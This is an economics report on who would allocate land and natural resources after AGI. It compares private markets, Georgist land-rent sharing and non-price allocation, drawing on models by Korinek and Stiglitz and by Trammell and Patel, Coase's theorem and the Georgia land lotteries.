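# Who allocates land and natural resources after AGI, and whether it can be done without scarcity prices

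## What stays scarce after AGI, and what a price does

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI and robotics able to do nearly all economically valuable work. If such machines could build more machines, labour would stop being the main limit on production, and most manufactured goods and many services would probably become very cheap. Building sites, ores, fresh water, radio spectrum and orbits would not become more plentiful in the same way. People would still want more of them than there are, so someone, or some procedure, would have to decide who uses which and for what. Some writers would leave that to private owners and markets. Others would keep markets but share out the income from land, and still others would hand the decisions to public planners or use rules such as lotteries and equal budgets. Much of the disagreement is about what prices do and whether a regulator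 could do it by other means.

AGI does not by itself end scarcity. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power ("compute") into any kind of useful work, and treats the quantity of compute separately. A society could have this knowledge and still lack the chips and energy to use it everywhere.

Four terms from economics recur in the debate. *Land* is everything useful that nature supplies and people cannot make more of, including minerals, water, spectrum and orbits as well as sites. *Capital* is the things people make for use in production, such as machines, buildings and data centres, and by extension the money that buys them. *Rent* is the income land earns because it is scarce, excluding any return on what people have built there. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative given up when a resource is put to a particular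 use.

Suppose a bare hectare beside a harbour would yield 50 a year with a robot factory on it, 40 with flats and 30 with a warehouse. Putting flats there means giving up the 50 the factory would have yielded, whatever anyone pays for the land. If the three potential users bid against each other, the factory's operator wins and pays a rent between 40 and 50. Nobody made the land, and the rent would be the same if its owner had done nothing for the past thirty years.

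### Three meanings of "capital loses meaning"

People who predict that capital will lose its meaning after AGI may mean any of three things, each of which would affect land differently: machines become so plentiful that owning one is worth little, money stops determining who gets what, or the people in control stop honouring ownership claims.

Cheap machines are the most ordinary of the three. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of a few families who own all the oases in a desert. A family that digs a new oasis earns more. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, and together the families earn less than before. Computing has behaved a little like this. In a recorded conversation, Patel, Trammell and the economist Alex Imas discussed a finding by the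 economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, although the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold.

The trend can reverse, though. Patel pointed out that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, because better models have made it more useful. Trammell and Patel do not expect robots to lose their value as the oases did. They argue that once labour is no longer a bottleneck, robots will stay useful even as they multiply, and the share of income going to robot owners will rise towards 100%. Musk, by contrast, expects so many robots that the economy becomes effectively infinite.

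Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, is the best-known proponent of the view that money will stop mattering. At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025, Musk said that currency would become irrelevant, although "constraints like electricity and mass" would remain, as Business Today reported in *Elon Musk says robots will kill jobs and cash* (2025). Later that month, Musk said on the podcast People by WTF that money "disappears as a concept" because nobody would need it any longer as "a database for labor allocation" (transcript in The Singju Post). In July 2026 Musk gave a date, saying "Money won't matter in 2036" in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk argues there that people want money for food, housing, transport and entertainment, so if robots supply more of these than anyone could consume, money has no further use.

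The word "housing" covers both a building, which robots can supply, and its location, such as a plot next to the park, which they cannot duplicate. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, asks what would decide who gets the larger home in the better location. Musk does not address this question when he describes money as a way of allocating labour. To support that account, he imagines a castaway on a desert island with a trillion dollars, which are useless because there is nobody to hire. But if there were a second castaway and only one spring, the two would have something to allocate even if neither ever worked for the other. Musk partly concedes this by expecting energy to become the "de facto currency", since a society needs such a currency only if energy, at least, is still scarce enough to be worth counting.

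Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, accepted the forecast with a condition. He wrote that money would not matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). His condition is about distribution, and it would hold even if every good were as easy to copy as software.

The essayist Rudolf Laine takes nearly the opposite view to Musk and argues that money would matter more after AGI than it does now. Talent is hard to buy at present, Laine argues, because it is scarce, outsiders struggle to recognise it, and the most gifted people often care about something other than pay. He gives the example of Blue Origin, which started two years before Musk's SpaceX, had more money for most of its history and employs almost as many people, yet has achieved far less. AI workers would remove all three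 difficulties. Once one AI researcher proves exceptional, anybody with enough computing power can run copies of it, and the copies would work whether or not the mission inspired them. A fortune would therefore buy more results than it does today, while people without one would lose the bargaining power that their labour gives them now.

Laine separately argues that even great abundance is finite, so somebody has to allocate it, and that prices will form wherever many parties trade, whether or not any human looks at them. Laine allows one exception, a single AI system that plans the whole economy.

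The argument about talent seems right as far as it goes. If every rich buyer can hire the same genius, hiring one no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others. Their advantages over each other then come from things they cannot copy, including land, minerals and water.

Ownership itself could stop mattering after AGI, but that would not make land any less scarce. Musk told The Economist that once AI is intelligent enough to be in charge, "controlling companies won't really matter". A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that fast technical change creates new forms of capital, which AIs understand better than people do, so the human share of capital falls to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel themselves assume that owners keep what they own unless a government taxes it away. A title deed is in practice a state's promise to remove intruders. If nobody will keep that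 promise, the deed is worthless, but the site is as useful as before and somebody will occupy it.

### What a price does

A price has three functions, and a small example shows all of them. Suppose a valley has 100 units of water a year. Its users want 160 units if water is free, 120 at a price of 3, and 100 at a price of 5.

The price of 5 *rations* the water, since every use worth more than 5 a unit gets its supply and every use worth less goes without. It also conveys *information*. If a glasshouse manager can install equipment that saves water at a cost of 4 a unit, it is worth buying, and the manager doesn't need to know that a new chip plant upstream raised the price of water to 5. The price also *rewards* new supply, because anyone who can desalinate water for less than 5 a unit can profit by bringing more into the valley.

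The reward is also income for whoever owns the spring, who collects 500 a year for the 100 units that nature supplied. For most produced goods, this income is hard to separate from the incentive to produce, because the goods stop coming if the payment stops. The two are easy to separate for a bare site, which is there whether or not anybody collects the rent. Minerals fall in between, because somebody has to find them and dig them up.

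A *scarcity price* is any number attached to a resource that rises until the amount people want equals the amount there is. The 5 in the valley is a *market price*, a scarcity price that comes out of buying and selling for money. A planner who knew what each use of water was worth could find a scarcity price without a market, by assigning the 100 units directly and then calculating how much one more unit would improve the plan's score. That gain is the *shadow price* of water, and nobody has to pay it. If the planner scores each use by what its users would pay, the shadow price is also 5. If the planner counts a poor household's gain for more than a rich one's, the shadow price will generally differ from 5, and different people will get the water.

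A *token price* is a scarcity price in a currency that the authority hands out by rule and that buys only the resource in question. The valley's council might give each resident 1,000 water tokens a year and let the price in tokens rise until requests add up to 100 units. Residents would still have to choose between a lawn and a pool, and the price would still show how badly others want the water. But a billionaire would have the same 1,000 tokens as everybody else. Tokens are a poor reward for supply, because the owner of a desalination plant has little use for a currency that buys only water.

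A regulator can ban the sale of water and still leave it with a scarcity price, so doing without market prices is a much weaker condition than doing without scarcity prices. The stronger condition describes a lottery, a queue, or *planning in kind*, in which an authority allocates physical quantities with no common unit of money. People who debate central planning often confuse the two conditions. They also tend to conflate prices with private property, though an economy can have one without the other. Trammell and Patel describe an economy with communist ownership and ordinary market prices. The state owns all the capital, but nobody plans centrally. AI entrepreneurs compete, each watching only the prices and local facts that affect its own venture, while citizens receive cash and choose what to consume.

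### Who gains when machines are plentiful and land is not

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz analyse how a fixed supply of land would affect incomes in an automated economy. They start with output Y = F(K, H + M), where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Because H and M are added together, a machine worker is a perfect replacement for a human one. Doubling every input doubles output, and each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output.

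Adding one machine worker raises output by the going wage, all of which the new machine earns, so the total income of everyone else is unchanged. But labour is now slightly more plentiful, which lowers the wage, and capital is slightly scarcer relative to labour, which raises its return. The existing workers' loss must therefore equal the capital owners' gain. In symbols, (H + M)F<sub>LL</sub> + K F<sub>KL</sub> = 0, where the first term is the fall in existing workers' total wages and the second is the rise in capital's income.

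In the long run, people respond to the high return by building more capital. If they can reproduce both capital and labour cheaply enough, the economy grows exponentially even without new inventions. In the simplest case, human wages return to their original level, but their share of the much larger economy falls toward zero. Korinek and Stiglitz call this outcome not too bad for workers, provided workers care about what they earn and not about what others earn.

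The outcome changes when land is added to the model. In their slides for the same conference, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) write output as Y = F(H + M, K, land) and mention energy as another possible fixed factor. The fixed factor eventually limits growth, human real wages fall, and the fixed factor's owners absorb all the rents. This happens because competition over time keeps the price of a robot close to the cost of building another, but doesn't limit the price of a site in the same way, since nobody can produce more land. The rents that go to land are the surplus left after machine owners earn enough to make replacing their machines worthwhile, so they are not all of income.

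Workers can become worse off even if land plays no part in production and their pay buys as many manufactured goods as before. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city where all activity is at the centre. Rich owners of assets take the homes nearby, and workers, whose wages have not changed, move to the edge and spend longer commuting.

Restrepo starts from a similar place but reaches a different conclusion. In Restrepo's economy, output eventually grows in step with compute, a human worker earns the opportunity cost of the compute needed to do the same job, and the share of income going to compute approaches 100%. Land earns nothing because the model leaves it out. Restrepo assumes that compute can grow without bound, and cites estimates that the world's capacity, now around 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, might reach 10<sup>54</sup> in the long run. Where physical work matters, Restrepo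 reinterprets "compute" as a bundle of energy and computing power. But if the panels and reactors need sites, or the chips need ore, then part of what Restrepo counts as income to compute would go to whoever owns the sites and the ore. The two results are compatible because Restrepo describes an economy before land becomes a binding constraint, while Korinek and Stiglitz describe one after it does.

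It is unclear who "the owners of irreproducible factors" would be. Law can create scarcity as well as nature, and Korinek and Stiglitz discuss the rents that innovators earn from patents. The gains also don't necessarily go to the places where the resources are. Trammell and Patel note that foreigners own much of the developing world's natural wealth, about half of it in South Africa. The result also assumes that ownership claims hold. If they do, Korinek and Stiglitz add, a government can tax land rent without reducing the supply of land, and the case for sharing that rent starts from this point.

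### How large land's share is, and what would make it grow

Trammell and Patel, citing Eden and Kuruc (2024), estimate that natural resources currently earn around 5% of world income. That share is far below its level in the distant past, and they see few signs of a rebound. They conclude that taxes on natural resources could do little to contain inequality for a long time, because a tax cannot raise more than the total income from those resources.

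In a footnote to the same essay, Trammell and Patel say the share is "much higher" if it includes urban land, whose value comes mostly from being near other people. They treat urban land separately because they expect the value of nearness to fade. Once machines do the work, investors can put a robot factory almost anywhere, and they will avoid cities that tax their sites heavily. If capital were perfectly mobile, they argue, the most that governments could raise from land and resources would fall back to about 5% of GDP. That may be true for factories, but people may still want to live near each other when they no longer need to. Since this debate also requires a broad definition of land, 5% is better read as a floor than as an estimate.

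Land prices also vary widely by place. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Raw land is still cheap in most places, and homeowners pay mostly for the building and the neighbourhood.

Whether the share grows depends on how easily machines can replace land. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage change in the ratio of machines to land that users choose when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. Substitution is easy when the elasticity is above 1 and hard when it is below 1, in which case users keep needing land almost no matter how expensive it gets.

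Take an economy where substitution is hard, with an elasticity of one half:

Y = 1/(0.95/K + 0.05/L)

Here K stands for everything people can reproduce, robots included, and the quantity of land, L, is fixed at 1. If land earns what one more unit of it would add to output, its rent is 0.05 × Y², so its share of income is 0.05 × Y. At K = 1, output is 1 and land's share is 5%, which matches the estimate for natural resources today. At K = 10, output is only 6.9, and land's share is 34%. At K = 100, output is 16.8 and the share is 84%. However large K gets, output stays below 20, and as it approaches 20, land's share approaches 100%.

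The result for machine owners resembles the oasis example. Their total income rises from 0.95 to about 4.5 when K reaches 10, then falls to about 2.7 when K reaches 100. By then, each unit of capital in the narrow sense, meaning machines, earns less than 3% of what it earned at the start, while the rent on the one unit of land has risen from 0.05 to about 14.

The outcome reverses if substitution is easy. For any constant elasticity σ, with the same starting shares, the income of land divided by the income of machines is

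(0.05/0.95) × K<sup>(1−σ)/σ</sup>

Land's share stays at 5% when σ is 1, because the exponent is zero and K drops out. If σ is above 1, the exponent is negative and the share falls as machines accumulate.

| Machines (K) | Land's share, σ = 0.5 | Land's share, σ = 1 | Land's share, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 34% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 84% | 5% | 0.5% |

The rent on land can rise even as land's share of income falls. At K = 100, the rent on the fixed unit of land is about 280 times its starting level if σ is 0.5, about 80 times if σ is 1, and between nine and ten times even if σ is 2. Land doesn't become free in any of these cases, so it still has to be allocated, though the share of the world's income at stake varies with σ.

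Nobody knows which column AGI would put the world in. The natural resource share may have declined for so long because substitution is easy. It may equally have declined because inventions such as better seeds and taller buildings save land, which has the same effect as adding to L. In the hard-substitution economy, if inventions make each hectare ten times as productive while machines multiply by ten, land's share stays at 5%. Past shares alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. If the second is right, land's share after AGI depends on how fast robots are built compared with how fast people or machines invent ways to use less land, and AGI would speed up both.

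Demand for land and ore also depends on what new goods people want. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past forecasting the effects of automation. This person might have expected people to get their fill of horses, yoghurt and yurts and then spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Trammell was explaining why spending might not shift towards human services, but the reasoning applies to land too. If the goods invented after AGI need little land or ore, spending can keep growing without increasing demand for either.

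Trammell and Patel guess that land's share will "presumably" reach 100% as the world nears technological maturity, the point at which there is little left to invent and people have filled the available space with solar panels and robot factories. They think it may stay low for a long time before then. The world would be in the table's middle or right-hand column while there is spare desert, and would move to the left-hand column as the desert runs out. That seems a reasonable guess for land as a whole, but it is much less informative about particular pieces of land, some of which ran out long ago.

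### Goods that stay scarce however rich people are

The economist Fred Hirsch gave the classic account of such cases in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He separated the material economy, where rising productivity can give everyone more, from the *positional* economy, where goods are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense, or lose value through crowding as more people use them. Positional goods include old-master paintings, senior posts, and quiet houses with views that other houses would spoil. Similarly, a spectator in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but not if everyone else does the same.

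Musk predicted a future in which everyone can have a penthouse, and NDTV reported on the debate that followed. Robots could build everyone a large flat with a terrace and a lift, but penthouses would stay scarce because a penthouse is the flat at the top of a building, and much of its appeal comes from being above the other flats. If AGI creates quadrillionaires, Trammell and Patel expect them to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but take no interest in the million or so single-family homes around Kansas City.

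Scarcity can even be part of what people pay for. Imas described to Patel an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered far more for a print by a human artist than for one by an AI. When the experimenters said there would be 500 copies, bids for the human print dropped sharply, but bids for the AI print did not change. Imas thinks the bidders wanted a connection with the artist, which 500 buyers cannot all have.

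Making everyone richer does not relieve this kind of scarcity. Suppose there are 50 houses on the best beach, and 10,000 households would each pay up to a tenth of their income for one. The 50 richest households get them. If AGI multiplies every income by ten, the bids and the price also rise tenfold, and the same 50 households own the houses. The other 9,950 can afford far more of everything robots can make, but they still can't buy a house on that beach.

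*Even Elon's Techno-Utopia Won't Make Money Meaningless*, in The Daily Economy, concludes that prices will go on rationing such goods because automation can't make desirable neighbourhoods abundant. The premise is sound, but it shows only that some households will not get a beach house, not that money will decide which ones. A lottery would pick 50 different households, a rota would give all 10,000 a day or two each year, and a public authority might pull the houses down and open the beach to everyone.

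## The view that private owners and markets should go on allocating land

One view is that the people who own land now should go on allocating it after AGI, by using it, renting it out or selling it. In most rich countries a public register already lists the owner of nearly every plot, so nobody would have to invent or agree on a new institution during very fast economic change. Libecap (2018), in *Property Rights to Frontier Land and Minerals*, argues that property rights settle who makes decisions about an asset and who bears the costs and receives the benefits of those decisions. They also give people reasons to invest and trade, and they limit the losses of open access, where anyone may take from a resource and nobody gains by conserving it.

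If the owner of the harbour hectare keeps a warehouse there, worth 30 a year, and turns down a factory operator who would pay more than 40, the owner bears the loss and so has a reason to notice it. An official who made the same mistake with public land would lose nothing personally. The owner doesn't need to think of the factory, because its operator can make an offer. Nobody has to judge whether the factory matters more than the flats, and many people who hold this view value that most. A family that wants to stay in an odd little house by the water, for example, doesn't have to persuade an official that its reasons are good.

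The case for private land markets depends on whether owners and buyers, or the AIs acting for them, find better uses for sites than anyone else would. AGI leaves this case largely intact. It does weaken a different argument for private property, that people will stop working unless they can keep what they earn, but that argument doesn't apply to land, which nobody's work made.

### Coase's argument, and what AI agents would change

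The best-known theoretical support for this view comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which imagines a farmer and a cattle-raiser on neighbouring land with no fence between them, so the cattle stray and destroy crops. Crops sell for $1 a ton. The first steer in the herd destroys one ton a year, the second two more and the third three more.

If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs him an extra $3. If the law lets the cattle roam freely, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the third steer removed, so keeping it means giving up $3. The cost and the size of the herd are the same either way, and the law affects only who pays whom.

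The same reasoning applies to the use of a field. Suppose the farmer clears $2 a year from a piece of land on which the cattle do $3 of damage, and the cattle-raiser is liable. The cattle-raiser can pay the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land unplanted, and both gain. Coase wrote that the amount depends on how shrewdly each of them bargains.

An encyclopedia article hosted by FindLaw credits George Stigler with the first formal statement of the Coase theorem, in 1966. The theorem holds only if bargaining costs nothing. Turtle Talk's *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase* summarises a rough test of how much that condition matters, from Palm Springs, California. In the late 1800s the federal government divided the area like a checkerboard, giving alternate blocks to the Agua Caliente tribe and to a non-Indian landowner, so the quality of the land was much the same on both sides.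 But legal restrictions made it hard to sell, mortgage or lease the tribe's blocks, and investors built very little housing there while the other blocks filled up. After the government relaxed the restrictions in 1959, the number of homes and the value of property on the tribe's land caught up.

AI could lower other barriers to trade. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) lists the work involved in using a market: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. Much of the cost of this work is human labour, and AI agents could do it for very little. Because an agent's time costs little, it can also carry on many negotiations at once and start them early. In one example, an agent begins haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

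Shahidi and colleagues do not conclude that markets would become efficient. Agents could swamp sellers with offers, and firms could respond to sharper buyers by making prices harder to compare. An agent also has to know what its client wants, which is fairly easy for a house seller, who cares mostly about price and speed, but harder for a buyer, who may care about the commute, the schools, the light and dozens of other things. Their chapter leaves superintelligence aside. AGI would presumably understand clients better than the agents the chapter describes, but it would also be better at withholding information to get a good price, which is a problem for Coase's argument.

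### The last owner to sell

Suppose a company wants to build a robot factory on ten adjoining plots. Each plot is worth 10 to its present owner, and the ten together are worth 150 to the company, so combining them creates a gain of 50 to share. The company buys nine plots for 11 each, spending 99. It could resell those nine for 90, but adding the tenth would give it a site worth 150. It will therefore pay up to 60 for a plot worth 10, and the last owner can ask for nearly that much.

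At a price of 60, the company has spent 159 on a site worth 150, and a company that foresees this loss may not start. Negotiating with all ten owners at once doesn't necessarily help, because every owner knows that the project needs every plot. If each insists on 16, the total is 160 and the deal collapses, even though all eleven parties would have gained at many other prices.

Economists call this *hold-out*. One defence is to buy the land anonymously. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney did this for Walt Disney World so that owners would not raise their prices. AI agents could manage hundreds of such purchases, though the owners' agents could also watch for the pattern. Another defence is a contract that binds nobody until all ten owners have signed, which AI could draft for almost nothing. The company would no longer risk being stuck with nine plots, but any owner could still refuse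 to sign for less than 16.

Using AI agents to make bargaining easier could even make hold-out worse. People usually settle partly because they have other things to do. An agent that can wait for years with almost no effort would help an owner hold out for a higher price.

### Why honest bargaining is hard

In that example everyone knew what a plot was worth to its owner. Usually only the owner knows, and has a reason to exaggerate. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a sale between one seller and one buyer who each know only their own valuation, and either of whom might value the object more. They proved that no procedure, including haggling, sealed bids and mediation, can complete every worthwhile sale, leave both sides willing to take part, and do without an outside subsidy.

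For example, a plot might be worth either 0 or 80 to its owner and either 20 or 100 to a buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. A sale is worthwhile in three of them, with gains of 20, 100 and 20. In the fourth, the plot is worth 80 to the owner and only 20 to the buyer, so there is no reason to sell and the gain is zero. The average gain over the four cases is 35.

Suppose some procedure completed all three worthwhile sales. A buyer who values the plot at 100 could pretend to value it at 20, and would then get it half the time and pay no more than 20 on average. That is a gain of at least 80 half the time, so the procedure has to give this buyer an expected gain of at least 40 for being honest. An owner who values the plot at 0 could likewise claim to value it at 80, and so must also expect at least 40. Buyers and owners of these kinds each appear half the time, so the gains they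 must receive average at least 20 + 20 = 40. The sales create an average gain of only 35. Either someone outside the sale supplies the missing 5 or more, or some worthwhile sales don't happen.

The theorem depends on assumptions about preferences, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* describes other preferences under which fully efficient trade is possible. The losses are also limited. In the example, a fixed take-it-or-leave-it price of 20 secures 30 of the possible 35. McAfee (2007) showed more generally, in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, that private information need not destroy more than half the gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. When many buyers want the same plot, their competing bids reveal much of what the seller needs to know, so the problem is worst between neighbours, who often have nobody else to deal with.

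Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, describes private information as a fundamental obstacle to agreement. Making labour cheaper with AI doesn't remove this obstacle, because it isn't a labour cost, and an agent serves its client well by keeping the client's true valuation secret. An AI that could work out people's valuations against their wishes would solve the problem, but a public planner could use that AI too, and the market would then lose one of its main advantages.

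### Georgia's land lotteries

We can't tell from theory alone how much these obstacles matter, since owners might work around them in a few years. Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, studied a case in which doing so took about 150 years.

In the early nineteenth century the state of Georgia evicted the Creek and Cherokee peoples and gave almost three quarters of its land to white settlers in eight lotteries. Bribery scandals over land in the 1790s had made politicians want a method that was hard to corrupt. Surveyors divided each area into equal lots, from 40 acres in one area to 490 in another. Officials drew names from one barrel and lots from a second. Winners didn't have to farm their land and could sell it at once, and the state published their names so that buyers could find them. If Coase's argument worked quickly in practice,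 the lot boundaries should soon have stopped mattering.

One page of the 1830 tax records for Lowndes County, from ten years after its land lottery, lists twenty farms in the county. Seven were still exactly 490 acres, and another nine were simple multiples or even splits of 490.

To test whether the survey lines themselves affected farm sizes, Bleakley and Ferrie compared the lottery area with counties up to 200 km away, where governments had allocated land by other methods. They assigned each outside county the lot size of the nearest lottery land. If lot sizes only reflected the soil, they should have predicted farm sizes equally well in both places, but the link was much stronger inside the lottery area. As late as 1880, each extra acre in the original lot was associated with about one more acre in the average farm, beyond any association outside. The effect had roughly halved by 1900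 and was gone by the middle of the twentieth century.

Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that the badly sized farms lowered land values in the lottery area by about 20% in the late nineteenth century, and that the loss had shrunk to a few percent by 1920. They assume that farms outside the area were close to the best size. Most of their alternative calculations for the earlier period give losses between 11% and 22%, and a comparison across one boundary inside Georgia suggests that the true loss may have been higher.

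Hold-out was one reason for the delay, since a farmer who wanted to double or triple in size needed particular neighbours to sell. Small changes had a different problem. Suppose two neighbouring farms have 100 acres each, the best size is 110, and the loss from being the wrong size grows with the square of the error. If one farmer buys 10 acres from the other, the buyer's loss falls from 100 to 0, but the seller is now 20 acres short and their loss rises from 100 to 400. No price would leave both better off, however well they bargained. The solution is to buy out a whole farm and divide it among all its neighbours, which requires many people to agree at once.

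AI would have helped with some of this. Many Georgia farmers left their land after a bad year and could not be traced, a problem that good records and tireless searching would mostly solve. AI could also design a swap among fifty farms that no human broker would have had time to work out, though each owner would still have a reason to hold out for more. AGI therefore seems likely to shorten the 150 years considerably, but there is no good evidence on how much.

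The study also offers some support for markets. Alabama and Florida also surveyed much of their land in grids, but sold it gradually to people who chose which lots they wanted and when. Farm sizes there did not stay tied to an imposed pattern. Bleakley and Ferrie conclude that the problem came from giving every lot an owner at the start, which left no unowned land next door for anyone to expand into.

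This matters most for resources that nobody owns yet, because whoever divides them up first can still choose the units. Bleakley and Ferrie cite a design for reallocating broadcast spectrum in which each station owns a right to a certain amount of bandwidth rather than to a particular frequency, so no single station can block a rearrangement. This design would be much harder to apply to sites, because a homeowner is unlikely to accept a right to "a quarter of an acre somewhere".

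### Who would end up owning the land

Even if trade worked smoothly, that would not show that the resulting ownership was fair. Coase's cattle-raiser keeps the same number of cattle under either law, but the choice of law determines whether he or the farmer is made richer, and Coase's argument gives no reason to favour either. Weiman (1991), in *Peopling the Land by Lottery?*, found that organised land markets in Georgia, for example, let large slaveholders buy up the best cotton land, often before they moved there, and pushed small farmers onto poorer soil. The market moved land towards those who could pay most for it, but much of the buyers' wealth came from slavery, and the state had just expelled the land's previous inhabitants.

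Trammell and Patel argue that ownership would become far more concentrated after AGI. Three things now limit large fortunes: wages rise and the return on capital falls as the rich accumulate capital, new entrepreneurs overtake old money, and heirs squander what they inherit. Full automation would remove the first two limits, and legal trusts that stop heirs from spending too fast could weaken the third.

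Small differences would then compound. If two equally rich families earn 10% a year, and one reinvests all of it while the other spends half, the first will be about ten times as rich as the second after 50 years and about a hundred times after 100. The rich may also earn higher returns, because some of the best investments are open only to large private investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

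Attitudes to risk also matter. If a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise, someone who stakes everything on every round has the highest average winnings but will almost certainly go broke, while someone who never bets gets no richer. Under the *Kelly rule*, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a bettor stakes a fifth of their money each time. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment options, people who roughly follow this rule will, given enough time, almost certainly own nearly everything. When the other differences are included, the winners are those who start richest, save most, take about the right amount of risk and can commit themselves to carrying on.

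Widespread home ownership would offer little protection. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, but this is mostly ordinary housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little value from automation. The same half owns about 1% of publicly traded shares, while the richest 1% own 54%. If the owners of those shares became vastly richer, they could outbid everyone else for any land they wanted.

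The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but finds the premises implausible. He argues that if AIs make all the important decisions, there is little reason to expect humans to remain the main owners of capital, or anyone to honour their claims. He also doubts that inequality would be bad in itself, since if everybody has a long and comfortable life, it may not matter much that somebody else owns a distant galaxy. He does worry that great wealth can buy power, and he thinks people without capital would need some redistribution to survive once their labour was worthless.

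The point about galaxies is good, but it doesn't carry over easily to land on Earth. Someone can own a galaxy without taking anything from other people's daily lives, but if they buy the local beach, their neighbours lose the use of it.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects to the economics. Labour's share of income can fall to zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task or capital keeps growing without limit. People will keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation and their preference for spending now. Fast progress makes machines obsolete quickly. If machines lose 30% of their value a year and savers want 3%, new machines must yield more than 33% for capital to keep growing, however many machines already exist. Any lasting bottleneck, such as land, would eventually push returns below that level. Capital's share might then settle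 at 70% or 80%. Albrecht adds that while labour still has value, a tax on capital would fall largely on workers, because people would save less and wages would drop.

This is a strong reply to the claim that workers' share must vanish, but a weaker one to the worry about concentration. With a capital share of 80%, a few families could still own most of the capital, and when growth slows, the most patient savers will keep accumulating after others have stopped. If land is the bottleneck, a growing part of income may go to landowners, which makes it more important who owns the land.

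Other forces could break up large fortunes. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers several, including that rich people might divide their money among very many children, and that voters might lose patience with immortal, unemployed plutocrats and tax them. According to the essay, the taxes are fairly likely, but the children probably wouldn't make much difference, since some of the rich would have few. The essay also predicts that land on Earth will soar in value if humanity spreads into space, which would favour whoever holds land at the start.

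Concentrated ownership would also change which uses of land count as efficient. Suppose a family would refuse to sell its cottage for less than 2 million, but could pay only 200,000 for it if somebody else owned it. A company values the site at 1 million. The family stays if it starts as the owner, but can't buy the cottage if the company does. Both outcomes are efficient in the economist's sense, because no further trade would benefit both sides. Coase's conclusion that starting ownership doesn't affect use fits firms, whose bids depend on what they can earn from a site, but it fits homes much less well, because what people can bid for a home depends on what they already have. Someone who likes markets but dislikes this result can try to change what people start with and leave them free to trade.

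## The view that markets should allocate land and everyone should share the rent

In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American economist Henry George proposed keeping land in private hands and on the market while the public collected its rent. His moral argument was that nobody made the land, so nobody has earned the rent from the land itself. His practical argument was that taxes on wages and buildings discourage work and construction, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land.

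George wanted to explain why poverty persisted as cities grew richer. In *Does Georgism Work?*, Doucet (2026) summarises his answer, which is that as a place improves, its landowners can charge more for benefits they did not create. Doucet, who works for a group that promotes land taxes, gives the example of daycare. A daycare has to cover its own rent and pay its staff enough to cover theirs, so landlords collect most of the increase in what parents pay.

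George's proposal changes very little about how the harbour hectare is used. The factory's operator still outbids those who want the site for flats or a warehouse, and everyone else can still see from the price what the site is worth. But the rent goes to the public, which could collect it by taxing land, by owning land and leasing it out, or by making owners put a price on their own property.

### A tax on land value

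A land value tax is a yearly tax on the value of a site without its buildings and improvements. Suppose a plot earns 1,000 a year and investors can get 5% elsewhere. The plot sells for 20,000, because 5% of 20,000 is 1,000. If the government then charges 5% of the plot's price every year, a buyer who paid 20,000 would owe the whole 1,000 in tax. The price therefore falls to 10,000, where the tax takes 500 and the remaining 500 is a 5% return.

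With rent R, interest rate r and tax rate t, the price P must satisfy R − tP = rP. This gives

P = R/(r + t), and revenue = R × t/(r + t)

| Yearly tax rate | Price of the plot | Yearly revenue | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2.5% | 13,333 | 333 | 667 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 100% | 952 | 952 | 48 |

A land value tax can't raise more than the rent, however high the rate. The landlord can't pass the tax on, because the tenant already pays as much as the next bidder would offer, and the tax gives no bidder a reason to offer more. The owner owes the same whether they build on the plot or leave it empty. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Land value tax*, a 2026 podcast, describes it as a tax that, unlike most, doesn't discourage people from working, investing or building.

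The whole loss falls on whoever owns the plot when the government announces the tax. Someone who paid 20,000 yesterday now has a plot worth 10,000, while someone who buys tomorrow pays 10,000 and earns the usual 5%. George's moral argument is weaker against an owner who bought last year out of wages. But borrowing 10,000 at 5% to compensate such an owner costs 500 a year, which is everything the tax raises. A government that compensates owners in full can therefore share out only later increases in rent. After AGI those increases might be most of the total rent, which is a reason to introduce the tax early.

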